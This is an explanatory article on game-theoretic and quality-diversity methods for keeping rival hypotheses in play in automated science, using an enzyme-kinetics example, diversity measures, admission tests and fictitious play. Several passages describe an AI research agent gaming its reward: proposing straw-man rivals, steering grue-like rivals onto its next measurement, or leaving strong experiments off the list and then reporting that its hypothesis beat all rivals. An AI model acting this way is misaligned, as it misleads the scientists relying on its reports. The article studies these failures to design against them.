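# Population, Archive and Quality-Diversity Methods for Keeping Many Rival Hypotheses in Play

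## Weak rivals, and the game between experiments and hypotheses

Population, archive and quality-diversity methods are search procedures that keep many different candidates at once, whereas an ordinary optimiser keeps only the best one it has found. Game theorists and researchers in evolutionary computation developed most of them, for playing games and solving design problems. A newer use is in automated science, where AI systems propose hypotheses and design experiments to test them. An experiment can only count in favour of a hypothesis if some other hypothesis predicted a different result, so the quality of the test depends on which other hypotheses are being considered.

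The advice to keep several hypotheses in play goes back at least to *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses*, a lecture by the geologist Chamberlin that *Science* printed in 1890. Chamberlin warned that investigators love their own explanations as parents love a child, and soon magnify the facts that suit the theory and neglect the rest. He advised them to develop every tenable explanation of a phenomenon and be a parent to all of them. The biophysicist Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, turned this advice into a routine. Researchers write down alternative hypotheses, devise an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them, run it cleanly, and repeat the process with the hypotheses that survive. Platt credited this routine for the speed of molecular biology, though later critics found his history too flattering. He also suggested asking which hypothesis a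 proposed experiment would disprove, a test he called "The Question".

### The weak-rival loophole

Take an AI research agent that studies an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction. The enzyme turns one molecule, the substrate, into another, the product. The agent proposes that the reaction rate rises with the amount of substrate and then levels off, because at some point every enzyme molecule is busy. This is the *focal hypothesis*, the one the agent puts forward for support. A *rival* is any alternative that an experiment is meant to tell apart from it. There are four here:

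- A: high concentrations of substrate inhibit the enzyme, so the rate climbs and then falls again.
- B: binding is cooperative, meaning that one bound substrate molecule helps the next to bind. The rate then starts off sluggishly, which shows only at low substrate.
- C: the product inhibits the enzyme, so adding product slows the reaction.
- W: the enzyme does nothing.

The agent can run three experiments. Experiment 1 measures the rate at high substrate, experiment 2 at low substrate, and experiment 3 after product is added. Training rewards the agent for *separation*, which is the difference between the outcomes predicted by the focal hypothesis and a rival, relative to the measurement noise. For simplicity, the agent scores 1 if the experiment separates the two hypotheses and 0 otherwise.

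If the agent also chooses the rival, it can choose W. All three experiments separate the focal hypothesis from W, so the agent collects full reward whichever one it runs, and biochemists learn nothing from the result. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward. Proposing W earns at least as much as proposing A, and the agent doesn't have to work out which experiment to run.

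W is a *weak rival*, or straw man. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of rhetorical contrasts in papers on language processing, defines a straw man in its instructions to annotators as something that "no competent author in the field would seriously adopt or defend". Platt's Question does not rule out W, since an agent that has proposed W can answer it. Chamberlin's word "tenable" does exclude W, but he left the investigator to judge what is tenable, and here the investigator has a reason to judge badly.

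Human researchers face a similar incentive. A new machine-learning method looks better when compared with a poorly chosen competitor, and *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) argues that, other things equal, papers with weak comparisons get into prestigious venues more easily and collect more citations. The argument is based on the field's preference for novelty and positive results.

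Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much stronger the comparisons could be in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*. They took 36 prediction tasks from papers in *Nature*, *Science* and Cell-family journals that had presented new deep-learning methods. For each task, they had a language model, Claude Opus 5, write a reasonable competing model with no pretrained weights and half an hour of running time on ordinary processors. They scored each competitor on a scale where 0 is the score of a trivial rule, such as always predicting the average, and 1 is the published model's score. The median score was 0.955, and on 12 of the 36 tasks the competitor matched or beat the published model. The trivial rule plays W's role here, since beating it is easy and proves little about the new method.

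The 0.955 should be discounted somewhat, because the documentation given to the model stated the published score for most tasks, and because the "simple" competitors included neural networks in 47 of the 157 scripts that produced a score. Still, the result is encouraging for anyone who wants to generate strong rivals automatically, at least when the rivals are predictive models that can be scored on a held-out test set, since rival explanations of a mechanism have no such ready-made test.

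Some existing systems already work roughly like the enzyme example. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoCog, in which language-model agents advocate two competing theories of how people make decisions. One agent designs an experiment for which the two theories predict different results, the system collects responses from people online, and another agent revises whichever theory did worse. These revisions give AutoCog some protection against strawmen, since a hopeless theory should not last many cycles. The starting theories also help, because the researcher supplies them, and Jagadish and colleagues supplied respectable ones. An agent that chose its own rival theory and was rewarded only for separating the two theories would have neither safeguard.

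### A second player who looks for the strong rival

One repair is to take the choice of rival away from the agent. A second model or search process, the *rival generator*, proposes the rival and earns reward when the chosen experiment fails to separate it from the focal hypothesis. The agent, as experimenter, still earns reward when the experiment separates the two. The game is zero-sum, so the generator's scores are the negatives of the experimenter's, which are as follows.

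| | A: substrate inhibits | B: cooperative binding | C: product inhibits | W: enzyme does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: high substrate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Experiment 2: low substrate | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Experiment 3: added product | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The table is idealised. A real run at high substrate also makes product quickly, so experiment 1 would give some evidence about C. Real experiments separate hypotheses to varying degrees and differ in cost. The rivals are also not exclusive, since a single enzyme can bind cooperatively and be inhibited by its product. Chamberlin emphasised this point. He thought that river valleys, glaciers and a sagging crust had all helped to form the basins of the Great Lakes. The table also has no column for a reworded version of the focal hypothesis. No experiment would separate the two, so a generator free to propose the rewording would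 win every time. Any working version of the game needs a rule that excludes such rewordings.

With the game set up this way, W is no longer attractive to the generator, because A always does at least as well. The two do equally badly against experiment 1, but A escapes experiments 2 and 3 while W does not.

In game theory, a *best response* is the choice that scores highest against a fixed opponent. The experimenter's best response to rival A is experiment 1. The generator has two best responses to experiment 1, B and C, which both limit the experimenter's score to 0.

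No single rival is safe, because for each there is an experiment that separates it, and no single experiment is safe either. Both sides therefore do better with a *mixture*, a set of probabilities over their options. Suppose the generator proposes A, B, C and W with probabilities a, b, c and w. Experiment 1 separates A and W, so its expected score is a + w. Experiment 2 scores b + w and experiment 3 scores c + w. The experimenter's best response takes the largest of these. Since a, b and c add up to 1 − w, the largest of them is at least (1 − w)/3, and so the best experiment scores at least

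(1 − w)/3 + w = 1/3 + 2w/3.

The generator's goal is to minimize this score, which reaches its minimum of 1/3 only when w is zero and A, B and C get one third each. If the experimenter runs the three experiments with equal probability, it catches each of A, B and C a third of the time and W every time, so the generator cannot push the score below 1/3. Any uneven mixture of experiments would catch at least one of the three serious rivals less often.

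These two mixtures form an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither side gains by changing its mixture alone. The expected score at equilibrium, 1/3, is the *value* of the game. When both sides play their best mixtures, one experiment in three, on average, separates the focal hypothesis from its rival.

*Exploitability* measures how far a mixture falls short of optimal play. For a mixture of rivals, it is the amount by which the best experiment's score against that mixture exceeds the value of the game.

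| Rivals in the mixture | Best experiment's score | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| W alone | 1 | 2/3 |
| A alone | 1 | 2/3 |
| A and B, half each | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| A, B, C and W, a quarter each | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| A, B and C, a third each | 1/3 | 0 |

The second row shows why to keep a *population*, a set of rivals held at the same time. A is a serious hypothesis, and the first run of experiment 1 against it is informative. But if A is the only rival, the experimenter can repeat experiment 1 forever and collect full reward, as it could against the strawman. The two middle rows show that adding one weak rival to a complete population does as much harm as leaving out a serious one.

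A mixture of experiments also has an exploitability, which is how far the generator's best response can push the score below 1/3. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) add up what each player would gain by switching alone to a best response. They use this total, which is 0 at equilibrium, as a distance from equilibrium. If the experimenter always runs experiment 1 and the generator always proposes A, the experimenter would gain nothing by switching and the generator would gain 1 by switching to B, so the total is 1.

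### The same game with noisy measurements

Statisticians have used this game for decades. Herman Chernoff's 1959 theory of sequential experiments assigns each state of the world an information number, which governs how fast well-chosen experiments can settle a question. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) restates that number as the value of a zero-sum game. According to *Active Anomaly Detection in Heterogeneous Processes* (2017), the experimenter's equilibrium mixture of experiments produces the observations that best distinguish a hypothesis from its closest alternative.

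Kartik, Nayyar and Mitra (2018), in *Sequential Experiment Design for Hypothesis Verification*, work the idea out for an experimenter who already leans towards one hypothesis and wants to confirm it, which is close to the agent's position. One player picks an experiment, the other picks an alternative hypothesis, and the score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)].

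Here p(y) is the probability of outcome y under the favoured hypothesis and q(y) is its probability under the rival. The sum is the average evidence against the rival from one observation if the favoured hypothesis is true. It is zero when the predictions coincide and grows as they differ more relative to the noise, so it is a graded version of the zeros and ones above.

Kartik and colleagues prove that the value of this game is the fastest long-run rate, per experiment, at which confidence in the true hypothesis can grow, with confidence measured as its log odds. Drawing experiments at random from the equilibrium mixture achieves this rate. They call the rivals with positive weight at equilibrium "critical". Experiments aimed at these rivals also rule out the others, and do so faster. In the enzyme game, A, B and C are critical, and W disappears three times as fast as any of them, although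 no experiment is aimed at it.

Their small worked case resembles the enzyme table and has two rivals and two experiments. Under the favoured hypothesis, the two outcomes of each experiment have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. One rival swaps these probabilities in the first experiment only, and the other swaps them in the second only. Each experiment therefore yields a divergence of about 0.83 (in natural logarithms) against one rival and zero against the other. An even mixture of the two experiments yields about 0.42 per trial against both rivals, which is the value of the game.

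In their simulations, random draws from the equilibrium mixture reached the maximal rate only very slowly. A rule that picked the experiment with the largest average divergence, weighting each rival by its current probability, came close to that rate much sooner. The equilibrium therefore describes the long run, and a lab with money for ten experiments should not follow it blindly. A second simulation added two experiments in which one outcome was almost impossible under a rival, which raised the divergence to about 2.7. A greedy rule that maximised the immediate gain in confidence mostly chose the slower pair instead. A table of zeros and ones would have given the fast and slow experiments the same score.

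In all of this work, the minimising player only has to choose from a finite list of hypotheses written beforehand. An AI research agent has no such list. Its rivals are whatever the generator proposes, so the guarantee of 1/3 holds only if it proposes all of A, B and C.

### Cycling and collapse

Suppose a single generator and an experimenter each learn by responding to the other's latest choice. The generator starts with A, and the experimenter responds with experiment 1. A now fails every time, so the generator moves to B, which experiment 1 cannot separate. The experimenter switches to experiment 2, the generator moves to C, and the experimenter switches to experiment 3. The generator can then go back to A, because the experimenter is no longer running experiment 1. Breaking ties differently changes the sequence (the generator might alternate between A and B and never reach C), but the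 sequence still never ends, because each new experiment is chosen to defeat the current rival.

This is *cycling*, endless switching among the same few answers, each beating the last, with no overall progress. Lanctot and colleagues call the procedure iterated best response and treat it as the special case that puts all the weight on the most recent opponent. In the familiar example of rock-paper-scissors, they note that the only equilibrium is to play each option a third of the time. A player who always answers the opponent's last move never reaches this equilibrium.

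A generator built on a language model samples its output at random, so it could in principle propose A, B and C in equal shares, but its reward doesn't favor doing so. Against a fixed experiment 1, always proposing B scores the same as any mixture of B and C, and higher than any mixture that includes A. A balanced mixture has an advantage only against an experimenter who can adapt, and a generator that trains against the latest experiment never faces one within a round.

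The reward curves don't show this problem. The experimenter's score is 0 just after the generator moves and 1 just after the experimenter moves, so an engineer watching the scores might mistake two models repeatedly learning to beat each other for progress. Exploitability does show the problem, because the rival currently offered has an exploitability of 2/3 in every round.

*Collapse* is a different failure, in which the generator's output narrows until it proposes only one rival or near-copies of it. It might offer "excess substrate blocks the active site", then "substrate binds at a second, inhibitory site", then "crowding at high concentration slows the enzyme". These differ as chemistry, but all three predict a falling rate at high substrate, so experiment 1 separates them all from the hypothesis they compete with. The experimenter keeps choosing experiment 1 and receives its full reward.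 The generator would get more reward by proposing something else, but training can only reinforce proposals it actually makes, and it has stopped making B and C. *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (Wang, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of narrowing in standard evolutionary searches that use language models to propose candidates.

A log of thirty rounds would show which of the two failures had occurred. If the generator cycles through all three rivals, the log contains ten As, ten Bs and ten Cs, so it includes every serious rival even though only one was in play at a time. If the generator has collapsed, the log contains thirty versions of A. Keeping old rivals and responding to their average, as fictitious play does, can therefore help with cycling but not with collapse, where the average is still A.

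## What counts as a distinct and serious rival

In the example of collapse, the generator kept producing new chemical explanations for the same fall in rate at high substrate concentration. A chemist would count three rivals, but an experimenter who can run only the three rate measurements would count one. Saying that a population holds many rivals therefore means little until its designers have decided how to count them and which candidates are good enough to count.

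### Wording, structure and prediction

Comparing the texts of two rival hypotheses takes the least computation. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content have vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when the texts have nothing in common. A program could treat two rivals as duplicates when their similarity exceeds a threshold such as 0.8.

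Answers to the same question get similar vectors even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues measured this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), using responses from 43 language models that Jiang, Chai and colleagues had collected for *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). A language model, Claude Fable 5, labelled the core idea of each response to 15 prompts. Pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70, and 20% of them exceeded 0.8. When a clustering algorithm grouped the responses instead, on 50 prompts, the median was 0.72 and 32% exceeded 0.8. This measure can treat a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief as duplicates. If scientific hypotheses behave like these responses, a filter set at 0.8 would wrongly merge between a fifth and a third of the pairs with different ideas.

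Hypotheses can be compared more strictly by structure, meaning their equations, their causal graphs or the families of mechanisms they belong to, but this requires a formal notation. The robot scientist Adam used logic to represent competing hypotheses about yeast genes, and chose experiments to distinguish between them (King, 2026, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*). *HypoSpace*, a benchmark for generating sets of hypotheses, treats two causal graphs as the same only if they have the same arrows between the same named nodes (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025).

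But different structures can predict the same experimental results. Suppose one graph says that X causes Y and Y causes Z, and a second adds an arrow straight from X to Z. In HypoSpace, an experiment perturbs one node and records which others respond. Both graphs predict that perturbing X changes Y and Z, while perturbing Y changes only Z, so no experiment of that kind can separate them, though holding Y fixed while perturbing X would. The same happens in the benchmark's genetic task, where a hypothesis is a logical formula that predicts a trait in the offspring from the mother's and the father's. "The mother has it" and "the mother has it, and the mother or the father has it" count as two hypotheses, although they agree in every family. One test case had a single observation and 40 valid formulas. Only eight different input-output rules fit one observation, so most of the 40 must duplicate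 one another's predictions.

The remaining definition compares those predictions directly. Let m(e) be the outcome that a hypothesis predicts for experiment e, and σ(e) the noise in that measurement. The distance between rivals h and h′ is then their separation in the best available experiment:

D(h, h′) = maxₑ |m_h(e) − m_h′(e)| / σ(e).

If D falls below, say, 2, the two hypotheses count as one rival in practice. Researchers who study games similarly compare strategies by their results against a set of opponents.

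Equations that look almost the same can be far apart on this measure. The enzyme's focal hypothesis has the standard form v = VS/(K + S), where v is the rate, S is the amount of substrate, V is the maximum rate and K is the amount of substrate that gives half the maximum rate. Rival A, inhibition by substrate, adds one term to the denominator: v = VS/(K + S + S²/Kᵢ). With V = 100, K = 1, weak inhibition (Kᵢ = 1000) and noise of 2 units, the predictions are as follows.

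| Substrate | Focal hypothesis | Rival A | Difference ÷ noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 90.9 | 90.1 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 99.0 | 90.1 | 4.5 |
| 1000 | 99.9 | 50.0 | 25 |

Whether two hypotheses make distinct predictions depends on which experiments someone can run. If their predictions match up to a concentration of 10 and differ at 100, they count as one hypothesis for a lab that cannot go beyond 10.

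The definitions therefore disagree in both directions:

| Pair of hypotheses | Wording | Structure | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substrate blocks the active site / substrate binds at a second, inhibitory site | Different | Different | Same in all three rate experiments |
| Saturating curve / the same curve with weak substrate inhibition | Similar | One term apart | Same at low doses, far apart at extreme ones |
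| X→Y→Z / the same graph with an added arrow X→Z | Similar | Different | Same if experiments only perturb single nodes |
| Product slows the enzyme / product does not slow the enzyme | Nearly identical | One link apart | Different once product is added |

The reward should depend on whether rivals make different predictions. Two rivals with the same predictions fill identical columns in the game's table, so rewarding a generator for both would reward it twice for one column. Structure is still worth recording, because labs acquire new experiments that can separate such rivals. For example, an engineered enzyme that lacks the second binding site would separate the first pair in the table, but merging the two in the store would remove the reason to build it. Wording is useful for little beyond catching verbatim repeats.

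### Measuring the variety of a whole set

The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a thousand ideas may each be novel compared with the literature and still come from a handful of templates. Scores for single ideas miss this repetition. Detecting it requires a measure of the whole set, and several exist.

The simplest is the mean pairwise distance, which ecologists know as Rao's quadratic entropy. For n rivals with distances dᵢⱼ,

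Q = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ.

The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng proposed in 2023, estimates an effective number of different items. It starts from a table K of similarities between every pair, with 1s on the diagonal. If λ₁, …, λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n, the score is

VS = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ).

It equals n when the rivals have nothing in common and 1 when they are all identical. A third option is the determinant of K, which is 1 for rivals with nothing in common and shrinks towards 0 as any one of them becomes redundant.

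Suppose A, B and C have zero similarity to each other, and a lazy generator adds exact copies of A.

| Set | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.67 | 3.0 | 1 |
| A twice, B, C | 0.63 | 2.8 | 0 |
| A ten times, B, C | 0.29 | 1.8 | 0 |

The determinant falls so sharply that it doesn't distinguish one duplicate from near-total collapse. Even an inexact copy, with a similarity of 0.95 to the original, cuts it to about 0.1. The other two measures fall gradually, though all three serious rivals are still present in the bottom row. Whether the copies do harm depends on how the game uses the set. If the generator chooses its own mixture, it can leave the copies out, and they only take up storage and computing. If the system draws rivals evenly from the set, experiment 1 separates ten draws in twelve, and exploitability rises from 0 to 1/2.

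A score for the set also gives the copier the same credit as everyone else. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which describes a training method called MoDA, avoids this by paying each answer for its distance from its nearest neighbour:

dᵢ = minⱼ≠ᵢ (1 − eᵢ·eⱼ)/2,

where eᵢ is the embedding of answer i. Two near-copies each earn almost nothing, while an answer that stands alone keeps its full reward. The original suffers along with the copy, which seems an acceptable price. The formula would work equally well with distances between predictions.

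None of these measures protects against strawmen, and some reward them. If the distance between two rivals is the share of the three enzyme experiments in which they predict different outcomes, then A, B and C are 2/3 apart, and W, the claim that the enzyme does nothing, is 1 away from each of them. The mean pairwise distance for A, B and C, counting each rival's zero distance to itself, is 0.44. Adding W raises it to 0.63, and even A and W alone score 0.50. A generator rewarded for diversity can therefore gain by proposing nonsense. MoDA's designers warn that models can exploit a pure diversity reward with irrelevant, malformed or needlessly long answers. Their method rewards distance only when an answer also passes a quality threshold.

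### The admission test

The corresponding threshold for rivals is an *admission test*, the set of conditions a proposed rival must meet before it can count in the reward. Three conditions cover most of what scientists mean by a serious alternative: the rival fits the data already collected, makes its predictions in advance, and is not needlessly complex.

W fails the test of fit, since a single earlier run in which product formed is enough to refute it. In HypoSpace this test is exact, because the data contain no noise and a program can verify that a hypothesis reproduces every observation. With noisy real data, the test needs a tolerance. MoDA sets a separate threshold for each prompt, based on the scores of five answers by the model before training, so that hard prompts get a lower threshold. A similar rule for rivals would require each rival to assign past data a probability within a stated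 factor of the one the focal hypothesis assigns. This would also prevent the agent from requiring rivals to fit the data better than its own hypothesis does.

Commitment excludes rivals such as "some other factor affects the rate", which would fit any data, past or future. An admissible rival has to state a probability for each outcome of each listed experiment before anyone runs one. Otherwise no one could calculate the separation. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, propose something close to this for AI science in general. Systems would have to enter hypotheses in a public, machine-readable register before any simulation or laboratory test. They argue that this adds one call to a software pipeline, whereas preregistration has always meant additional work for human teams.

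The condition that a rival not be needlessly complex is harder to state. A curve with ten adjustable constants can pass through any ten data points, so its good fit is little evidence for it. Rival A needs one more constant than the focal hypothesis, but it includes a known chemical mechanism. "Needlessly" should exclude the curve but not Rival A, and a cutoff on the number of constants cannot fully capture that distinction.

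### Gerrymandered and equivalent rivals

The worst cases easily meet the fit and commitment conditions. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue", which applies to things examined before some time t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Before t, every green emerald examined is also grue. The observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, yet the two hypotheses predict different colours for emeralds first examined after t.

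A generator of rivals can produce many hypotheses that follow this pattern. "The rate follows the saturating curve at every concentration except 37, where it is zero" makes a definite prediction and fits all the data if nobody has measured at 37. Suppose there are n untested concentrations and the generator chooses with equal probability among n such rivals, each with its exception at a different concentration. Whichever concentration the experimenter tests, the chance of catching the chosen rival is 1/n. The value of the game is therefore at most 1/n, so with a hundred concentrations the experimenter scores 0.01 on average, and a finer list pushes that score towards 0.

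If a rival agrees with the focal hypothesis in every available experiment, as a rewording does, the value immediately becomes exactly 0. All experiments then receive the same reward, so the experimenter learns nothing from training.

A dishonest agent can also exploit grue-like rivals. If it can influence which rival it faces, it does best to choose one whose exception lies at the next point it plans to measure. Unlike W, that rival fits all past data, and the next run refutes it. The exception then moves to the following point, and the agent gets credit for another refutation.

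You can't detect the trick from the game's table, because A and "everything is normal except in experiment 1" have the same column (1, 0, 0). A chemist prefers A because it has a mechanism behind the departure from normal, and that mechanism has consequences at neighbouring doses and for related molecules.

Equivalent rivals also arise in practical science. Chen and colleagues cite the problem of locating brain activity from electrodes on the scalp, where infinitely many arrangements of sources produce identical readings, and some of those arrangements are physiologically plausible. A good remedy has to remove the grue patterns while acknowledging that these plausible rivals remain.

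**Complexity penalties.** One can penalize the generator for every symbol in its hypothesis. The rival with an exception at 37 then incurs a penalty for its extra clause, and the generator drops it if the penalty outweighs the gain in the game. Goodman's reply is that simplicity depends on the vocabulary. Let "bleen" apply to things examined before t if they are blue, and to others if they are green. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green". Engineers can weaken this objection by fixing the notation before the game starts, but a generator allowed to coin new terms will undo their work. The size of the penalty is also hard to set, because A's equation is the focal one plus a term, and a heavy penalty removes A along with the exceptions. A penalty also does not remove an equivalent rival that is as short as the focal hypothesis.

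The designers could instead give each rival a prior probability and limit the generator's mixture accordingly, so that silly exceptions receive almost no weight. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses after an experiment are the prior odds times the ratio of the result's probabilities under the two hypotheses. If the hypotheses are equivalent, that ratio is always 1, so experiments never change the prior odds.

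The larger objection is to the source of the priors. The agent has a reason to rate strong rivals as improbable, and a prior taken from the literature favours consensus. Bisht and colleagues recall that in 1982 Shechtman saw a five-fold diffraction pattern, which an accepted theorem ruled out for periodic crystals, and that he faced years of hostility before winning a Nobel prize. Language models don't seem to be reliable judges of hypotheses either. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' ratings of hypotheses with ratings by the scientists whose preprints had inspired those hypotheses. No prompted model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on novelty, feasibility or probability of being true.

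**A feasible separating experiment.** The last remedy admits a rival only if at least one experiment on an agreed list would separate it from the focal hypothesis by some minimum δ. This excludes rewordings and exact equivalents. It also guarantees that the value of the game is at least δ/n, where n is the number of experiments on the list, because an experimenter who picks among them with equal probability has at least a 1/n chance of picking one that separates any given rival. In the enzyme game, with δ = 1 and n = 3, this lower bound is the familiar 1/3.

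This rule can exclude the true explanation if the lab cannot yet distinguish it from the others. The agent may then report that its hypothesis beat all rivals. An agent that controls the list of experiments also has an incentive to leave off any that would admit a rival that might beat its hypothesis. The rule also admits the exception at 37 if 37 is on the list.

No remedy is enough by itself, but each misses different cases. Only the feasibility rule deals with exact equivalents, so it seems the natural condition for entry, with someone other than the agent setting the list of experiments. A complexity penalty in a fixed notation can then deal with the arbitrary exceptions that remain. Priors are best kept for ranking rivals that have passed both tests. Equivalents that fail the feasibility rule should be published in a separate list with the result, so that readers know which explanations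 the experiments could not distinguish.

### How well language models supply distinct rivals

All of this assumes a generator that can propose many different rivals. HypoSpace is the cleanest test of that ability, because its designers can enumerate every valid answer. Its three tasks are inferring causal graphs from perturbations, reconstructing stacks of blocks from a top-down view, and finding logical formulas for inherited traits. A model makes as many proposals as there are valid hypotheses, with access to its earlier ones. Chen and colleagues report the share of proposals that fit the data (validity), the share that do not repeat earlier ones (uniqueness), and the share of all valid hypotheses found (recovery).

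On small problems with six-node graphs, the best models of 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4) each recovered over 99% of the valid graphs, against 7% for the older GPT-4o. When the number of valid graphs rose to 160, all three still produced only valid ones, but recovery fell to 71%, 72% and 58% respectively. Drawing uniformly at random from the 160 graphs, with no memory of earlier draws, would recover about 63% in 160 draws, and models that could consult their earlier answers should have done much better.

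Chen and colleagues explain the shortfall by the shape of the model's distribution. If K favourite hypotheses carry a share α of the probability, then N independent draws find on average at most

K + N(1 − α)

different ones. With five favourites and α = 0.99, 160 draws yield fewer than seven. Sampling more helps very little, and in the hard version of the formula task, tripling the number of proposals changed recovery by −1, +2 and −10 percentage points for the three models they tried. Raising the randomness of the sampling made no consistent difference.

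On hard formula problems, every model recovered 0% of the valid hypotheses with four or five logical operators. This is the most dramatic number in the paper, but probably the least worrying. There are only sixteen possible rules for two yes-or-no inputs, and AND, OR and NOT can express fourteen of them with two operators or fewer, so most of the long formulas the models missed must repeat the predictions of short ones. The drop on causal graphs may be inflated in the same way, since graphs with different arrows can predict the same responses. In the benchmark's one case from real data, a set of six yeast genes, there was little collapse among the stronger models. GPT-5 and Grok-4 found every consistent hypothesis, and DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 86%, while the other three models found none that fitted.

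Evidence on open-ended questions is less clear because nobody can list all the valid answers. Jiang and colleagues gave 100 such prompts to more than 70 models and sampled 50 responses per prompt from each. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to a prompt exceeded 0.8. Responses from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, so switching models added little variety. For example, most models described time as a river when asked for a metaphor about it.

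Schaeffer and colleagues dispute how much of this is repetition of ideas, because pairs of responses with different ideas already score about 0.70. They still conclude that some of the effect is real, since pairs in the original data exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas do. In 750 new responses about time from 15 models, 80.5% used the river, but 36 other images appeared at least once, mostly in responses that offered several metaphors. Among responses that used only one metaphor, the effective number of images was 1.9. Neither team collected a usable human baseline, so it's unclear how often people would say "river".

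Bisht and colleagues ran the experiment closest to rival generation. They gave 12 models from four providers the text of 102 papers in materials science and biology, and had each model propose ten new hypotheses per paper. Hypotheses from different models were nearly as similar to each other (0.64 in materials, 0.69 in biology) as repeated samples from a single model (0.72 and 0.76). Taking ten hypotheses from ten models instead of from one model raised the Vendi score from 2.9 to 3.6 in materials and from 2.6 to 3.1 in biology.

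A Vendi score of about 3 for hypotheses from ten models is compatible with three rivals or with ten. Ten hypotheses that all have a similarity of 0.70 to one another score about 3.2, and 0.70 is the similarity Schaeffer and colleagues found for pairs with different ideas. Their figure comes from everyday chat prompts, and the similarity between different ideas may well be higher or lower for hypotheses about a single paper. To tell how many rivals such a set contains, someone would have to label the ideas or, better, work out their predictions. The comparison between one model and ten is more robust, and it suggests that adding models is a weak remedy. Whether those models also share the same errors is a separate problem.

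Bao and colleagues found a gap in model-generated hypotheses that does not depend on a similarity threshold. They extracted research puzzles from 121,640 recent preprints and had 26 models propose hypotheses. Chat models without explicit reasoning clustered tightly, while reasoning models spread over a wider region. But every model proposed null hypotheses (claims of no effect or no difference) less often than the human scientists did, and web search did not fix this. The omission is serious for a rival generator because a null such as "the drug does nothing" is often the rival that a clinical trial most needs to exclude, though other nulls, such as "the enzyme does nothing", are strawmen. Designers can easily fix this gap by adding the null hypothesis to the population by hand.

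General fixes have had mixed results. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their metaphor prompt, such as an instruction to avoid whatever most models would say. All five increased the spread of the embeddings, but the effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to at most 4.0, which was not statistically significant. Chen and colleagues asked for hypotheses at each level of complexity in turn. Grok-4's recovery of complex formulas rose from 0% to 17%, while GPT-5's overall recovery fell by 8 points. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) report that *Mechanist*, a system that studies the inner workings of AI models, produced less diverse hypotheses when they removed its graph of 13,000 earlier studies, so varied source material may help.

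Training looks more promising. MoDA gives one model six numbered roles and rewards each for an answer unlike the other five, provided it meets the quality threshold. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model produced 40 different shades, compared with 18 before training. Shades of blue are easy to tell apart, but to train a generator of rival hypotheses this way, engineers would have to replace the distance between texts with a distance between predictions, and calculate it for every new proposal.

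## Fictitious play, or answering the average of past opponents

A generator that can propose A, B and C is of little use if the experimenter forgets each rival when the next one arrives, as happened when the enzyme game cycled. In *fictitious play*, each side keeps a tally of all the other's past moves, treats the tally as a mixture, and chooses the best response to that mixture.

In *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions*, a RAND Corporation report, Brown (1949) presented several procedures for computing the solution of a game. He published one of them, fictitious play, as a book chapter in 1951. Berger (2007) points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that Brown's players take turns. Nearly all later authors have both players choose at once.

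### Nine rounds of the enzyme game

When the two sides take turns, each round of the enzyme game starts with the generator, which looks at the tally of experiments and proposes the rival that those experiments would have separated least often. The experimenter adds this rival to the tally of rivals, then runs the experiment that separates the most entries in that tally. Each side breaks ties by taking the first option in the order A, B, C, W or 1, 2, 3.

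| Round | Rival | Experiment | Rivals so far (A, B, C) | Experiments so far (1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | B | 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 2, 0, 0 |
| 3 | B | 2 | 1, 2, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |
| 4 | C | 2 | 1, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 0 |
| 5 | C | 2 | 1, 2, 2 | 2, 3, 0 |
| 6 | C | 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 1 |
| 7 | C | 3 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 2 |
| 8 | A | 3 | 2, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 3 |
| 9 | A | 3 | 3, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |

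In round 2, the only experiment so far separates neither B nor C, and the tie goes to B. The experimenter has now seen A and B once each, so experiments 1 and 2 tie and it repeats experiment 1. It switches to experiment 2 in round 3, when B has appeared more often than A. W never appears, because every experiment separates it.

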